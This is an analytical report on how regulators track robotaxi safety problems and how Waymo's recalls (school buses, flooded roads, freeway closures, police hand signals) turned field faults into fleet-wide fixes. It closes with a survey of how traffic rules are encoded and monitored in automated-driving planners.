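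The federal order is NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in 2021 and last amended in 2025. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) describes the current rules. A company must report a crash if the ADS was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. The company has five days to report if someone dies or goes to a hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or the car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Other crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the driverless car struck something.

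The order thus leaves out most cases in which another driver lightly bumps a stationary robotaxi, but it covers crashes that a robotaxi contributes to without touching anything. Companies must also report allegations before verifying them, which suits an early-warning system because verification would delay the warning.

Several groups asked NHTSA to collect more data. The agency refused to require reports of near misses because of the extra burden, and refused to add mileage because the order isn't meant for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between companies. NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes two hours of staff time, and near-miss reports would be a real burden if each took that long. The burden would probably be much smaller for a file that software produces automatically, like California's spreadsheet of braking events. The refusal to collect mileage is harder to defend, since NHTSA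 can't tell from the reports alone whether a company's crashes are rising faster than its driving.

The White House budget office approved the order's data collection for three years in March 2023, and in May 2026 NHTSA applied to reinstate it for three more. Companies kept filing in the meantime, as Tesla's reports of its August crashes show. NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. If it withdrew the order instead, California would still require the same reports for crashes in the state. Covington, a law firm that advises on the rules, notes that the state and federal duties overlap. NHTSA wants to reduce such overlaps and has urged states to align their requirements with its own.

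A crash-based order can miss events like one in June 2026, when an empty Zoox car drove into a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and had no cones around it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the car braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. Zoox reported the event to NHTSA five days later, as required by the federal exemption its cars operated under. It later recalled its whole fleet of 105 cars to update the software.

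The general order would not have required that report without a collision. Yet the event was part of what NHTSA called "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders, in a July 8 letter quoted in Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). When NHTSA approved Zoox's commercial service later that month, it required the company to report inappropriate stops as well as crashes (Carrier Management, 2026). Zoox needed an exemption because its cars have no steering wheel. A company whose cars have steering wheels can avoid these conditions, although its cars can block a fire engine just as easily.

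UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a manufacturer to monitor safety-relevant incidents after its cars go on sale and to report critical ones to the authority that approved the cars. A broader UN regulation on automated driving, drafted for a vote in June 2026, would extend in-service monitoring to systems like those in driverless taxis. These regulations apply under a 1958 agreement that neither the United States nor China has joined, so they don't bind the countries with the largest fleets.

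### Why California stopped counting disengagements

For years, the best-known signal about automated cars was the disengagement. California's older rules required companies testing automated cars to report their mileage and how often someone switched off the ADS because it had failed or because safety required it. People often used miles per disengagement as a simple score for comparing companies.

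The number of miles driven per takeover depended heavily on how readily the person in the driver's seat took over. Suppose two companies have equally good systems and each drives 100,000 miles. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and they do so 20 times. The other tells them to wait until a collision looks likely, and they do so four times. The second company appears five times better, although it has been taking more risk.

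A company could also improve its score by testing on quiet suburban streets, while a competitor that sought out difficult junctions to learn from them would look worse. The reports covered only testing, so they were no help in judging Waymo's commercial service, which became the largest driverless operation in the state.

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* concludes that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine interventions. Stakeholders had asked the DMV to replace them with the narrower reports of system failures, which they said would avoid burdensome overreporting. Companies benefit from having less to report, but the criticism of the old reports was sound.

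The replacement still relies on someone at the company to decide whether a driver took over because of a malfunction or out of caution, and a company that wants fewer failures on its record has a reason to call it caution. Hard-braking reports are better in this respect because a physical threshold triggers them.

### The rate of remote help

No regulator in the table receives data on how often cars request help, and all seven companies that Senator Markey questioned declined to disclose it. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that the companies are hiding how autonomous their cars are, and singles out Tesla because its staff can also drive the cars. The senator's report doesn't include the companies' reasons.

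One plausible reason is competition, since the rate would help rivals and investors judge how advanced a system is. Another is that the number is easy to misread, since it includes requests that the cars end up resolving alone. A company could publish at least three different rates:

- requests the cars send
- requests a person answers
- answers that change what the car does

The last of these would best show how much the cars depend on people, but it is the hardest to measure because someone has to work out what the car would have done otherwise.

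If companies had to publish the number of requests, they might lower it by making the cars ask less often, much as a test driver could lower the disengagement count by waiting longer to take over. That would be bad if the requests were catching mistakes. Publishing the request rate together with the number of wrong answers and long stops would make such a change harder to hide.

None of this is a reason to withhold the figures from a regulator that would keep them confidential. A company that wants a driverless permit in California must already describe what triggers remote assistance, how quickly staff respond, and the average and maximum delays in the connection. Requiring the number of requests per thousand miles as well would be a small step. It would help the DMV judge whether a company has enough staff for a day like the blackout, which the DMV can't tell from a staffing ratio alone.

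### Did the update help?

Even a well-defined signal can mislead when the numbers are small. For example, a hypothetical fleet might have 12 immobilizations in 4 million miles, roughly the distance Waymo's cars covered in a week in early 2026, and five in the next 4 million miles after a software update. That drop could be due to chance rather than the update.

The rate has dropped 58%, from 3 immobilizations per million miles to 1.25. But the number of immobilizations in a given week varies by chance, even if the cars don't change. If immobilizations occur independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. This model gives a 95% confidence interval for each count, which is a range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with that count.

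| | Immobilizations | Rate per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 12 | 3.0 | 1.6 to 5.2 |
| After the update | 5 | 1.25 | 0.4 to 2.9 |

The intervals overlap, so a true rate of 2 per million would fit both weeks. A direct test is better, though, because overlap alone doesn't show whether the rate changed.

Imagine that the update did nothing. The fleet drove the same distance in both weeks, so each of the 17 immobilizations was equally likely to fall in either one, like a coin landing heads or tails. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5, in either direction, is

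$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{17}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{17} = \frac{18{,}804}{131{,}072} \approx 0.14.$$

If the update had no effect, a difference this large would appear about one time in seven. Researchers usually want that probability to be below one in twenty before they treat a difference as established, so the week's data don't settle whether the update helped. A large improvement is still the best single guess.

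If the same rates continued for a second week on each side, the counts would be 24 and 10, and the probability would fall to about 0.02. A smaller fleet might need months to reach that point. Even a large fleet would need far longer for serious crashes, which are much rarer than immobilizations.

The calculation is also too optimistic about real fleets. Immobilizations come in clusters, because one blackout or blocked street can stop dozens of cars, and a single bad afternoon could account for most of the 12. The company may also have issued the update because the week before was unusually bad, in which case the count would probably have fallen anyway. Running the old and new software on two halves of the fleet during the same week would avoid much of this distortion, because both halves would face the same weather and blocked streets.

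The definition of an immobilization can also distort the comparison. If the update lets assistants guide more stuck cars out of the lane, fewer cars will need retrieval and the count of immobilizations will fall, even though the cars may still block traffic for just as long.

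## How a fault seen on the road becomes a fix for the whole fleet

Evidence of a fault on the road makes a fleet safer only if somebody acts on it. When Waymo concludes that its automated driving system (ADS) has a safety defect, it has to file a recall report with NHTSA that includes a dated account of how it responded. These accounts are the best public record of how one car's mistake leads to a change in thousands. But Waymo writes them for its regulator, so it's worth comparing them with what school districts, police and passengers recorded.

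### From an event to a recall

Waymo's reports from 2025 and 2026 describe roughly the same steps:

1. Someone notices an event. It may be Waymo's own monitoring staff, a police officer or a reporter.
2. Engineers look for similar events and a common cause.
3. The Field Safety Committee decides whether to limit where or when the cars drive, and whether a software fix should go out ahead of the normal schedule.
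4. Engineers test the fix and install it on part of the fleet at a time.
5. The Safety Board decides whether to conduct a recall.
6. Waymo files the report, and NHTSA can later investigate whether the remedy worked.

The recall often comes after the fix. Between 2022 and 2024, Waymo cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers in at least seven low-speed crashes. The company finished updating the cars in December 2024 and filed the recall months later, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. Federal law requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA once it decides that a defect affects safety, even if it has already fixed every car.

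In most recalls, owners take their cars to a dealer for the repair. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it has no other owners to notify. The recall still puts the chronology of the fault on the public record and gives NHTSA a specific remedy to check. In its letter about one of these recalls, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA also reminded Waymo that it had to submit eight quarterly reports followed by three annual ones.

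### School buses

Waymo designed the ADS to avoid holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. On August 20, 2025, it released software that changed how the ADS predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the ADS sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road. The rule about priority vehicles was older, but it caused this behavior only in combination with the August release, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

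| Date in 2025 | Days since first known event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 20 | – | Waymo issues the release, which reaches most of the fleet in mid-September |
| September 22 | 0 | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on while the stop arm is still out |
| September 25 | 3 | First of 12 police citations that Waymo links to the fault |
| October 17 | 25 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
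| October 30 | 38 | The Field Safety Committee approves an early fix |
| November 5 | 44 | The first cars receive the fix |
| November 17 | 56 | Every car has the fix |
| December 2 | 71 | The Safety Board decides on a recall |
| December 10 | 79 | Waymo submits the recall report |

Waymo told NHTSA that its field monitoring had caught the September 22 event, which did not lead to a citation. But Waymo recognized the event as the first of a series only after engineers investigated a rising rate of such passings in October.

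NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened its investigation because of a media report about an incident in Atlanta, also on September 22. A Waymo car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and passed close to students who were getting off. Waymo's report describes a car that slowed to 5 mph, so the two accounts may or may not describe the same event. The committee approved the fix 13 days after the investigation opened, but the dates alone can't show whether NHTSA's interest sped up Waymo's engineers, who may have been about to finish anyway.

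Waymo doesn't report any interim limit in this case, although the Austin school district asked it to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo by email whether it had complied and whether it planned a recall. Waymo refused the district's request, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

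Stopping service for about eight hours a day would have been costly, and some riders would have switched to human drivers, who also pass school buses. The Safety Board considered how often human drivers do this before it decided on the recall. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the November software made the cars better than human drivers at this, but gave no figures. Still, Waymo could have tried something narrower, such as keeping cars off streets with scheduled bus stops for those few weeks.

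Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the fix. According to The Robot Report, the Austin school district had recorded 19 cases when it wrote to Waymo, five of them after the company had assured it that the software was updated. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the count had reached 23 by late January 2026. Another car passed a bus on March 25 while children were boarding.

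On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency's reason was that "a majority of incidents occurred after the ... remedy date", according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

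The fix may have worked even if most of the incidents happened after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. Nearly a year passed between the fix and the query, and by early 2026 the fleet was driving more than four million miles a week. Leaving out the summer vacation, the cars may have driven about nine times as far after the fix as with the fault. If there were three times as many incidents after the fix, the rate per mile would still have fallen by about two-thirds.

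It's also unclear which incidents NHTSA is counting. In Austin, at most nine of the first 23 cases came after Waymo's assurance, so the agency must have many later reports or reports from other cities. Waymo has received no citations since March, which is encouraging, but a citation requires an officer or a camera to catch the car, and schools were closed for part of that time.

The fix probably removed one of several causes of the problem. In the January 12 case in Austin, a remote assistant wrongly told the car that the bus's signals were not active, which no change to the rule about priority vehicles would have prevented. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six such passings in Atlanta since May 2025. Any that happened before the August release must have had another cause.

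### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The fault was in the car's decision to continue after it had detected the hazard.

Waymo responded the same day by barring its cars from higher-speed roads when and where flooding was more likely. It did this with weather controls and changes to the cars' maps, and left the driving software unchanged. Four days later, the Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. Waymo wrote in its May 6 report to NHTSA that it was still developing the final remedy, and on May 11 the agency told it to file an amended report once it could describe that remedy.

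The interim limits were quick to impose, but they depend on knowing where a road will flood. About a month later, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and because some of its cars had driven into flooded areas, SFist (2026) reported. If these cars were on slower streets, the April limits may have worked as designed but covered too few roads. If they were on the faster roads the limits were meant to cover, Waymo's weather controls had failed to identify the danger. Either way, suspending service in whole cities suggests that Waymo no longer trusted its ability to identify the dangerous roads.

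### Freeway construction in the spring

On April 11, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a sign closing a freeway ramp and into a planned construction zone. Five similar events followed on April 19. The Field Safety Committee started reviewing them the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it learned about closures and responded to them.

These measures may have helped with planned closures, but seven cars still entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. Waymo said one cause was that the ADS gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. This resembles the school-bus fault, in which the ADS gave too much weight to getting out of a bus's way.

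Elliot Slade was riding from San Mateo to San Francisco with his fiancée that month when their Waymo robotaxi went through a construction zone. He said the car sped up despite signs and lights, and that police chased it until it left the highway for a residential neighborhood. Waymo gave him three free rides worth up to $40 each, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

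The committee restricted freeway driving again on May 19, and a recall followed. The first version of the report to NHTSA, dated June 17, describes the remedy in one general sentence, although Waymo had begun installing the software the day before. According to the July 2 version, the update improved the recognition of construction zones, ranked them above other freeway hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also made its remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered a zone.

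Waymo's cars probably returned to freeways in two stages, which would explain why sources give different dates. Waymo told NHTSA that it "began to resume freeway operations" on June 25, but Holt (2026), in *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again*, dates the return to July 29. A Waymo spokesperson described the July change as "welcoming riders on freeways again", according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*. So June 25 is most likely when the cars resumed freeway driving without paying passengers, and July 29 is when passengers returned, in Phoenix first and then in the other cities. That would have given Waymo about a month to test the new software on freeways before the public rode on them.

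Waymo said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that passenger service would resume "across its entire service area, including areas with construction".

### The return of the problem in the fall

Waymo cars were involved in eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and in three more on November 9, according to Rivers.

In the best-known case, near Burlingame, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) dates this to November 5, which would put it in the earlier group. But the number of cars matches the three incidents of November 9, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026), published on November 17, places the event in the previous week, which also fits November 9 better. If Potter's date is right, three more cars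 made the same kind of mistake four days after Burlingame.

We can't tell from Waymo's event counts whether the June fix made its cars better at avoiding closed lanes. Waymo reported 13 events in the 37 days from April 11 to May 18, and 11 in the 39 days from October 1 to November 9. But by the fall the fleet had grown by about 600 cars, and Waymo had added freeway service in Austin in September. In the spring, the committee's restrictions had also kept cars off some freeways for part of the time. A fair comparison would need the number of freeway miles the cars drove or closures they encountered in each period.

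The company's response had changed too. In May, its committee restricted freeway driving the day after seven cars entered closed lanes. In the fall, there were eight incidents over five weeks, but Waymo announced no freeway-wide limit, and the first one that fall came from the state. Incidents spread over weeks may look like bad luck in a way that seven in one day would not. Waymo called the fall events "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter.

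### The traffic break and California's order

On November 6, the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco so workers could clear debris. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in such a traffic break, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes, so that nobody can pass and a gap opens ahead.

A Waymo car tried to pass anyway. Video shows it speeding past stopped traffic, and it briefly drove on the shoulder. It stayed back only after several officers blocked it with their cruisers. The Highway Patrol said it had no communication with Waymo about the incident, according to Freedom Bunker.

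Hogan thinks the car would probably have avoided hitting anything. During a traffic break, workers walk onto the road because they believe it is empty, so a car arriving at freeway speed may endanger people who aren't looking for it.

The DMV issued its order on November 11, using powers it had gained in April, and the order became public on November 17. It covers Waymo's driverless permits for both commercial service and testing, bars the company from running any car on a California freeway without a human driver, and has no end date. Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, and the DMV will then review whether they can return to freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

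The order covers more than the fault Waymo fixed in June. A car that recognized every cone but still tried to pass a traffic break wouldn't comply with it. The DMV hasn't published a pass mark, such as a number of closures the cars must handle correctly, so it's unclear how much evidence would be enough.

By November 17, Waymo had also suspended freeway driving in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, its freeway markets outside California. On November 19 it filed the recall of its whole fleet over the closed lanes. The software remedy was still in development at the end of the month. The interim remedy is to stay off freeways.

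### Police hand signals

The recall Waymo filed the same day concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the crash behind it. On May 8, 2026, an officer at an intersection signaled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Cross traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction.

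Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a federal report of what appears to be the same crash, in Austin. It lists a speed of 8 mph, property damage and no reported injuries. The car had apparently treated the officer's signal as applying only while it could see the officer, whereas a human driver would normally remember being told to wait.

Waymo began installing an update in mid-September and finished on November 6, about six months after the crash. AutoSpies attributes the late recall partly to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how driverless cars should handle manual traffic control.

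Waymo completed this update on the same day its car tried to pass the Highway Patrol. The car may have had the new software and still tried to pass, because the update dealt with intersections and a rolling line of patrol cars on a freeway is a different situation. A human driver who has learned to obey an officer at an intersection doesn't need separate training for a freeway, but this case suggests that a software fix can apply much more narrowly.

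### How long each fix took

The table counts days from the first known event in each case. Where it gives two numbers for a fix, the first is the day installation began and the second is the day every car had it.

| Case and first event | Who noticed first | Days to an interim limit | Days to a software fix | Did the problem return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, September 22, 2025 | Waymo's field monitoring | No limit reported | 44 and 56 | Yes, with passings until at least March 2026 |
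| Flooded roads, April 20, 2026 | Apparently Waymo | 0 | None by May 11 | Yes, within about a month, under the interim limits |
| Construction zones, April 11, 2026 | Apparently Waymo | At least 9; 1 after the May 18 events | 66 and 79 | Yes, from October |
| Police signals, May 8, 2026 | Waymo, through a crash | No limit reported | About 130 and 182 | No reported repeat at an intersection |
| Closed freeway lanes, October 2026 | Unclear | Up to 41, by state order | None by November 30 | Freeway driving still suspended |

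The first event in a filing is only the first that Waymo found, so the cars may have had these faults for longer. Waymo imposed interim limits fastest when it could define the danger by place or weather. A fault that could appear wherever a school bus stops is harder to avoid by limiting where or when the cars drive.

Some recurrences are stronger evidence than others that a fix failed. The flooding problem returned while Waymo had only interim limits in place. The school-bus and construction problems returned after software updates, though perhaps from different causes. The police-signal update is too recent to judge.

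### One update for every car

A ticket for passing a school bus in Austin may stop one human driver from doing it again, but it doesn't improve anyone else's driving. Waymo corrected the priority-vehicle fault in 3,067 cars within 12 days of starting the update, and installed the construction software on 3,871 cars within 13. The ability to correct so many cars so quickly is the strongest reason to expect driverless fleets to improve over time.

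However, 38 of the 56 days between the first school-bus event and the last updated car passed before the Field Safety Committee approved the fix. Most of the time that could be saved is therefore in noticing a pattern and finding its cause, and better information from outside the company could help with both. The bus cameras in Austin were recording violations while Waymo's engineers were still working out what was wrong.

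The ability to update every car also spread the fault. According to Waymo, its cars didn't make this mistake before the August release. By late September, most of the fleet could make it on any street with a school bus, whereas human drivers don't all start making the same new mistake in the same month.

Releasing software in stages is supposed to prevent this, and the August release did take about four weeks to reach most of the fleet. A rough calculation shows why the early stages might not have revealed the fault. Waymo linked 12 citations to it over about seven weeks, in which the fleet drove about 14 million miles, or one citation per 1.2 million miles. Suppose that 5% of the fleet had used the new release for the first four weeks. (Waymo hasn't published the real share.) Those cars would have driven about 400,000 miles, so the expected number of citations is

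$$\frac{400{,}000}{1{,}170{,}000} \approx 0.34,$$

and the chance of seeing none at all is $e^{-0.34} \approx 0.71$. Citations undercount the passings, but even if the true number were twice as high, the early stage would have had about an even chance of showing nothing.

Waymo could have made the early stage larger or longer. A 20% stage over the same four weeks would have had about a 75% chance of producing at least one citation, but a single citation among thousands of ordinary trips might not have looked like the start of a pattern. Longer stages would also delay every improvement in a release, including fixes for older faults. The November school-bus fix went out in stages too, and each extra week would have left more cars on the road with the faulty version.

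Testing for specific situations before a release avoids some of this trade-off, because a simulation can show the new software thousands of stopped school buses in a day. But this testing works only for situations engineers think to include. Stopped school buses would be an obvious choice after September 2025, but a patrol car weaving across a freeway may not have been one until November 2026.

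## Traffic law inside the driving software

Engineers can write down a traffic rule once and have software apply it wherever it holds, even though they can't test a software release in every situation. They can build the rule into the car as a constraint, a penalty or a monitor, and the choice matters most when obeying the rule is inconvenient.

The rule against crossing a solid line can be written as a constraint, a cost or a monitor. If it is a constraint, the planner, the part of the ADS that chooses the car's path and speed, discards every path that crosses the line. If it is a cost, crossing adds a penalty, and the planner may still cross when the alternatives are rated worse. A monitor checks whether the car crossed the line, either during the drive or afterwards, but doesn't choose the path.

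The 23 Waymo cars that lined up behind a van on Brannan Street behaved as though the double solid line were a constraint they could not violate. In the school-bus recall, the ADS seemed to weigh staying stopped against other goals, because it moved to avoid blocking another vehicle.

### Constraints and costs

Constraints have a practical drawback: if no path satisfies all of them, the planner has nothing to choose from. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, avoid this in a research prototype from Torc Robotics, Daimler Truck's self-driving subsidiary. Only the physical limits on acceleration, steering and speed are constraints. Everything else is a cost, even avoiding collisions. The costs fall into four tiers (safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency), and the planner tries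 to keep this total low:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{4} \rho_j \sum_{k} s_{j,k}^2, \qquad \rho_1 \gg \rho_2 \gg \rho_3 \gg \rho_4.$$

Here $s_{j,k}$ is how far the plan breaks the rules of tier $j$ at moment $k$, and $\rho_j$ is the weight of that tier. Squaring makes the penalty for small violations very small. Going 1 centimeter over a boundary adds one ten-thousandth of the penalty for going 1 meter over.

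In simulations of 150 recorded traffic scenes, the planner complied with 16 safety and traffic rules about as well, on average, as the human drivers in the recordings, but its compliance with speed limits was 2.3 percentage points lower. Ten times a second, the planner also records how far it is departing from each rule, so an engineer can find out afterwards which rules it compromised and for what.

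Many planners contain no explicit traffic rules, because they learn from recordings of human driving or by trial and error. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tested how well planners obey 34 traffic signs in simulations based on real Moscow streets. In some tests the illegal route was the shorter one. Standard planners obeyed the sign and reached the destination in only 2.9% to 9.0% of cases. After the researchers retrained one of them on examples of lawful driving, its score rose from 5.9% to 72.3%. The standard planners scored low partly because they were given no explicit information about the rules. Even so, a planner can do well on the usual measures of collisions and progress while ignoring signs.

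### Writing a rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about time, with operators such as "always" and "until". A program can check whether such a statement is true of a drive. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) splits each traffic rule into a premise, which states when the rule applies, and a conclusion, which states what the driver must do. Exceptions go into the premise.

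A school-bus rule might read: whenever the car has stopped for a school bus that is showing its signals, it stays stopped until the signals are off. In many US states, oncoming drivers on a divided highway don't have to stop, so the premise needs an exception for them. In symbols, the rule is

$$G\big((b \land s \land v \land \neg d) \Rightarrow (v \; U \; \neg s)\big).$$

The letter $b$ means that a school bus is ahead, $s$ that its signals are on, $v$ that the car is stationary, and $d$ that a divider separates the car from an oncoming bus. $G$ means "at every moment", $\land$ "and", $\neg$ "not", $\Rightarrow$ "if … then", and $U$ "until".

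This rule applies only once a car has stopped, so a car that never stops could pass the bus at full speed without breaking the rule. A second rule has to require the stop. The standard definition of "until" also requires the signals to go off eventually, so if the bus breaks down with its lights flashing, the car can't satisfy the rule however long it waits.

Writing every rule by hand is slow, and traffic law differs between places and changes over time. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, had a language model derive driving requirements from 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law. They scored its output by how closely the wording matched requirements written by people, with 1 as a perfect match. The model scored 0.73 on what a driver must do and 0.77 on what a driver must not do, about twice as high as the best alternative. The output may be good enough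 for a first draft, but a lawyer would still need to check it.

### What the car must perceive

A formula is useful only if the car can determine whether each term is true. The table lists the terms of the school-bus rule.

| Term | What the car must establish | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| $b$, bus ahead | The vehicle is a school bus and is ahead on the same road | Other large yellow vehicles; a bus half hidden by traffic |
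| $s$, signals on | The red lights are flashing or the stop arm is out | A single image can catch a flashing lamp while it is dark |
| $v$, stationary | The car's speed is effectively zero | Speed measurements are never exact, so engineers must choose a threshold |
| $d$, divider | A barrier or median separates the car from the bus | The map may be out of date; a painted median may not count |

If the car gets $s$ wrong, it can break the law while satisfying the formula. In Austin, the remote assistant gave a wrong answer about a school bus's signals, which in effect made $s$ false, so the rule no longer applied. A monitor relying on the same answer would have recorded no violation.

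Some legal terms are even harder to program because the law doesn't define them. Chinese law, for instance, forbids a lane change that would "impede" other vehicles, but the software needs a numerical threshold for what counts as impeding.

### What monitors found on recorded driving

A live monitor checks the car during the drive, so it can't see what the car will do next, as a monitor working from the full recording can. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *No driver, No Regulation?*, distinguish live monitors by the information they use. One that uses only the car's movements may be unable to tell whether a car moving right is changing lanes or illegally overtaking. One that also receives the car's plans can warn before the violation. Adding predictions of what other road users will do gives the most advance warning but makes the results less stable.

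In a later study, *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran a movement-based monitor on two collections of drone recordings from China. The recordings cover about five hours of highway traffic and 16 hours at four city intersections. The monitor checked whether human drivers complied with six articles of Chinese traffic law.

| Rule | Cases checked | Share in violation |
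|---|---|---|
| Speed limits, including minimum speeds | 18,953 | 95% |
| Following distance on highways | 18,261 | 84% |
| Not driving on a lane line for long | 4,181 | 4% |
| Not impeding others when changing lanes | 3,729 | 19% |
| Traffic lights | 12,994 | 10% |
| Not interfering with straight traffic when turning | 5,467 | 2% |

Chinese law sets minimum highway speeds, up to 110 km/h in some lanes, and a minimum following distance of 50 meters. Hardly anyone could comply because the highways were congested. Esterle and colleagues warn that a violation rate close to 100% probably means someone formalized the rule incorrectly. Here the formula follows the text of the law but omits an exception for traffic jams that any police officer would presumably make.

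To define "impede", Yu and colleagues checked whether each lane change risked a crash or made the car behind brake noticeably or swerve. They then chose the minimum gap that best separated the harmless lane changes from the others. Among 767 lane changes, this threshold wrongly flagged 160 and missed 8. The false alarms, about 21% of lane changes, are a serious weakness in a monitor meant for law enforcement and could account for most of the 19% violation rate in the table.

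In a more limited test on an automated truck, the monitor handled three staged violations at a test site. Each check took about 1.3 milliseconds, which is fast enough to run while driving.

A violation rate also depends on which vehicles it includes. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, defines a stop-sign rule that requires a car to stand still for three seconds, within a meter of the line, before crossing it. About 90% of vehicles recorded at two German intersections complied, but most of the recorded vehicles never faced a stop sign and so complied automatically. That would mean more than a fifth of the drivers who did face one broke the rule. Most of the violators rolled slowly over the line, and some stopped on it or just after it.

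Recordings of driving used to train automated systems contain both traffic violations and measurement errors that look like violations. Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, examined four collections of these recordings. Between 0.04% and 1.76% of the vehicles and other road users in them crossed solid lines. One collection also contained speeds of almost 100 meters per second, or over 220 mph. Software that imitates such recordings could learn from both the violations and the errors.

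Jian and colleagues monitored 20 automated vehicles from research institutions at a Chinese competition, where the vehicles drove on real roads among simulated traffic. Of the 20, 85% crossed lane markings illegally, and more than half failed to yield to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians at crosswalks. The researchers suggest that many systems detect an ambulance as a physical object but do not represent its legal priority.

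These figures don't show that automated vehicles break the law more often than people do. The organizers designed the 15 test scenarios to provoke violations, and the researchers counted the share of vehicles that committed each kind, not the number of violations per mile. The vehicles were also research systems, so the results are weak evidence about commercial fleets.

### When rules conflict

Some conflicts are in the law itself. Esterle and colleagues found that German law gives traffic on a highway's main carriageway the right of way, but also requires drivers to let cars from an ending lane merge in turn. The law doesn't make either rule an exception to the other. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes combining formal versions of rules to find such contradictions before a car meets them.

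Other conflicts depend on the situation, so the planner needs a way to rank rules.

| Method | How it chooses between two paths | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | Compares them on the top rule, and on lower rules only to break a tie | No benefit, however large, justifies breaking a higher rule |
| Rulebook | Ranks rules, but can leave some equal or unranked against each other | No answer when two unranked rules conflict |
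| Weighted costs | Adds up the penalties for each path | A big enough gain on a minor rule can outweigh a major one |

*Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) ranks rules strictly, so with three rules, a path that satisfies only the top one beats a path that satisfies only the other two. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses a rulebook and scores how badly a path breaks each rule, for example by how many meters the car strays into the next lane, so the planner can prefer a small violation to a large one.

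Suppose an ambulance comes up behind a car that has stopped for a school bus. The ambulance has to wait if the software ranks staying stopped above making way, but the opposite ranking may send the car past children crossing the road. Using weighted penalties instead of a ranking could produce a worse result, because the car's choice can change as time passes. If leaving early carries a penalty of 100 points and each second of blocking the ambulance adds 5, the car waits 20 seconds and then drives past the bus, whether or not the children have finished crossing.

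Part of this conflict comes from the wording. The law is meant to keep cars from passing the bus, so the rule could let the car move as long as it doesn't pass. The car could then pull toward the curb and satisfy both rules. On a street too narrow for that, I expect most people would put the children first, since the bus driver can also hear the siren and end the stop.

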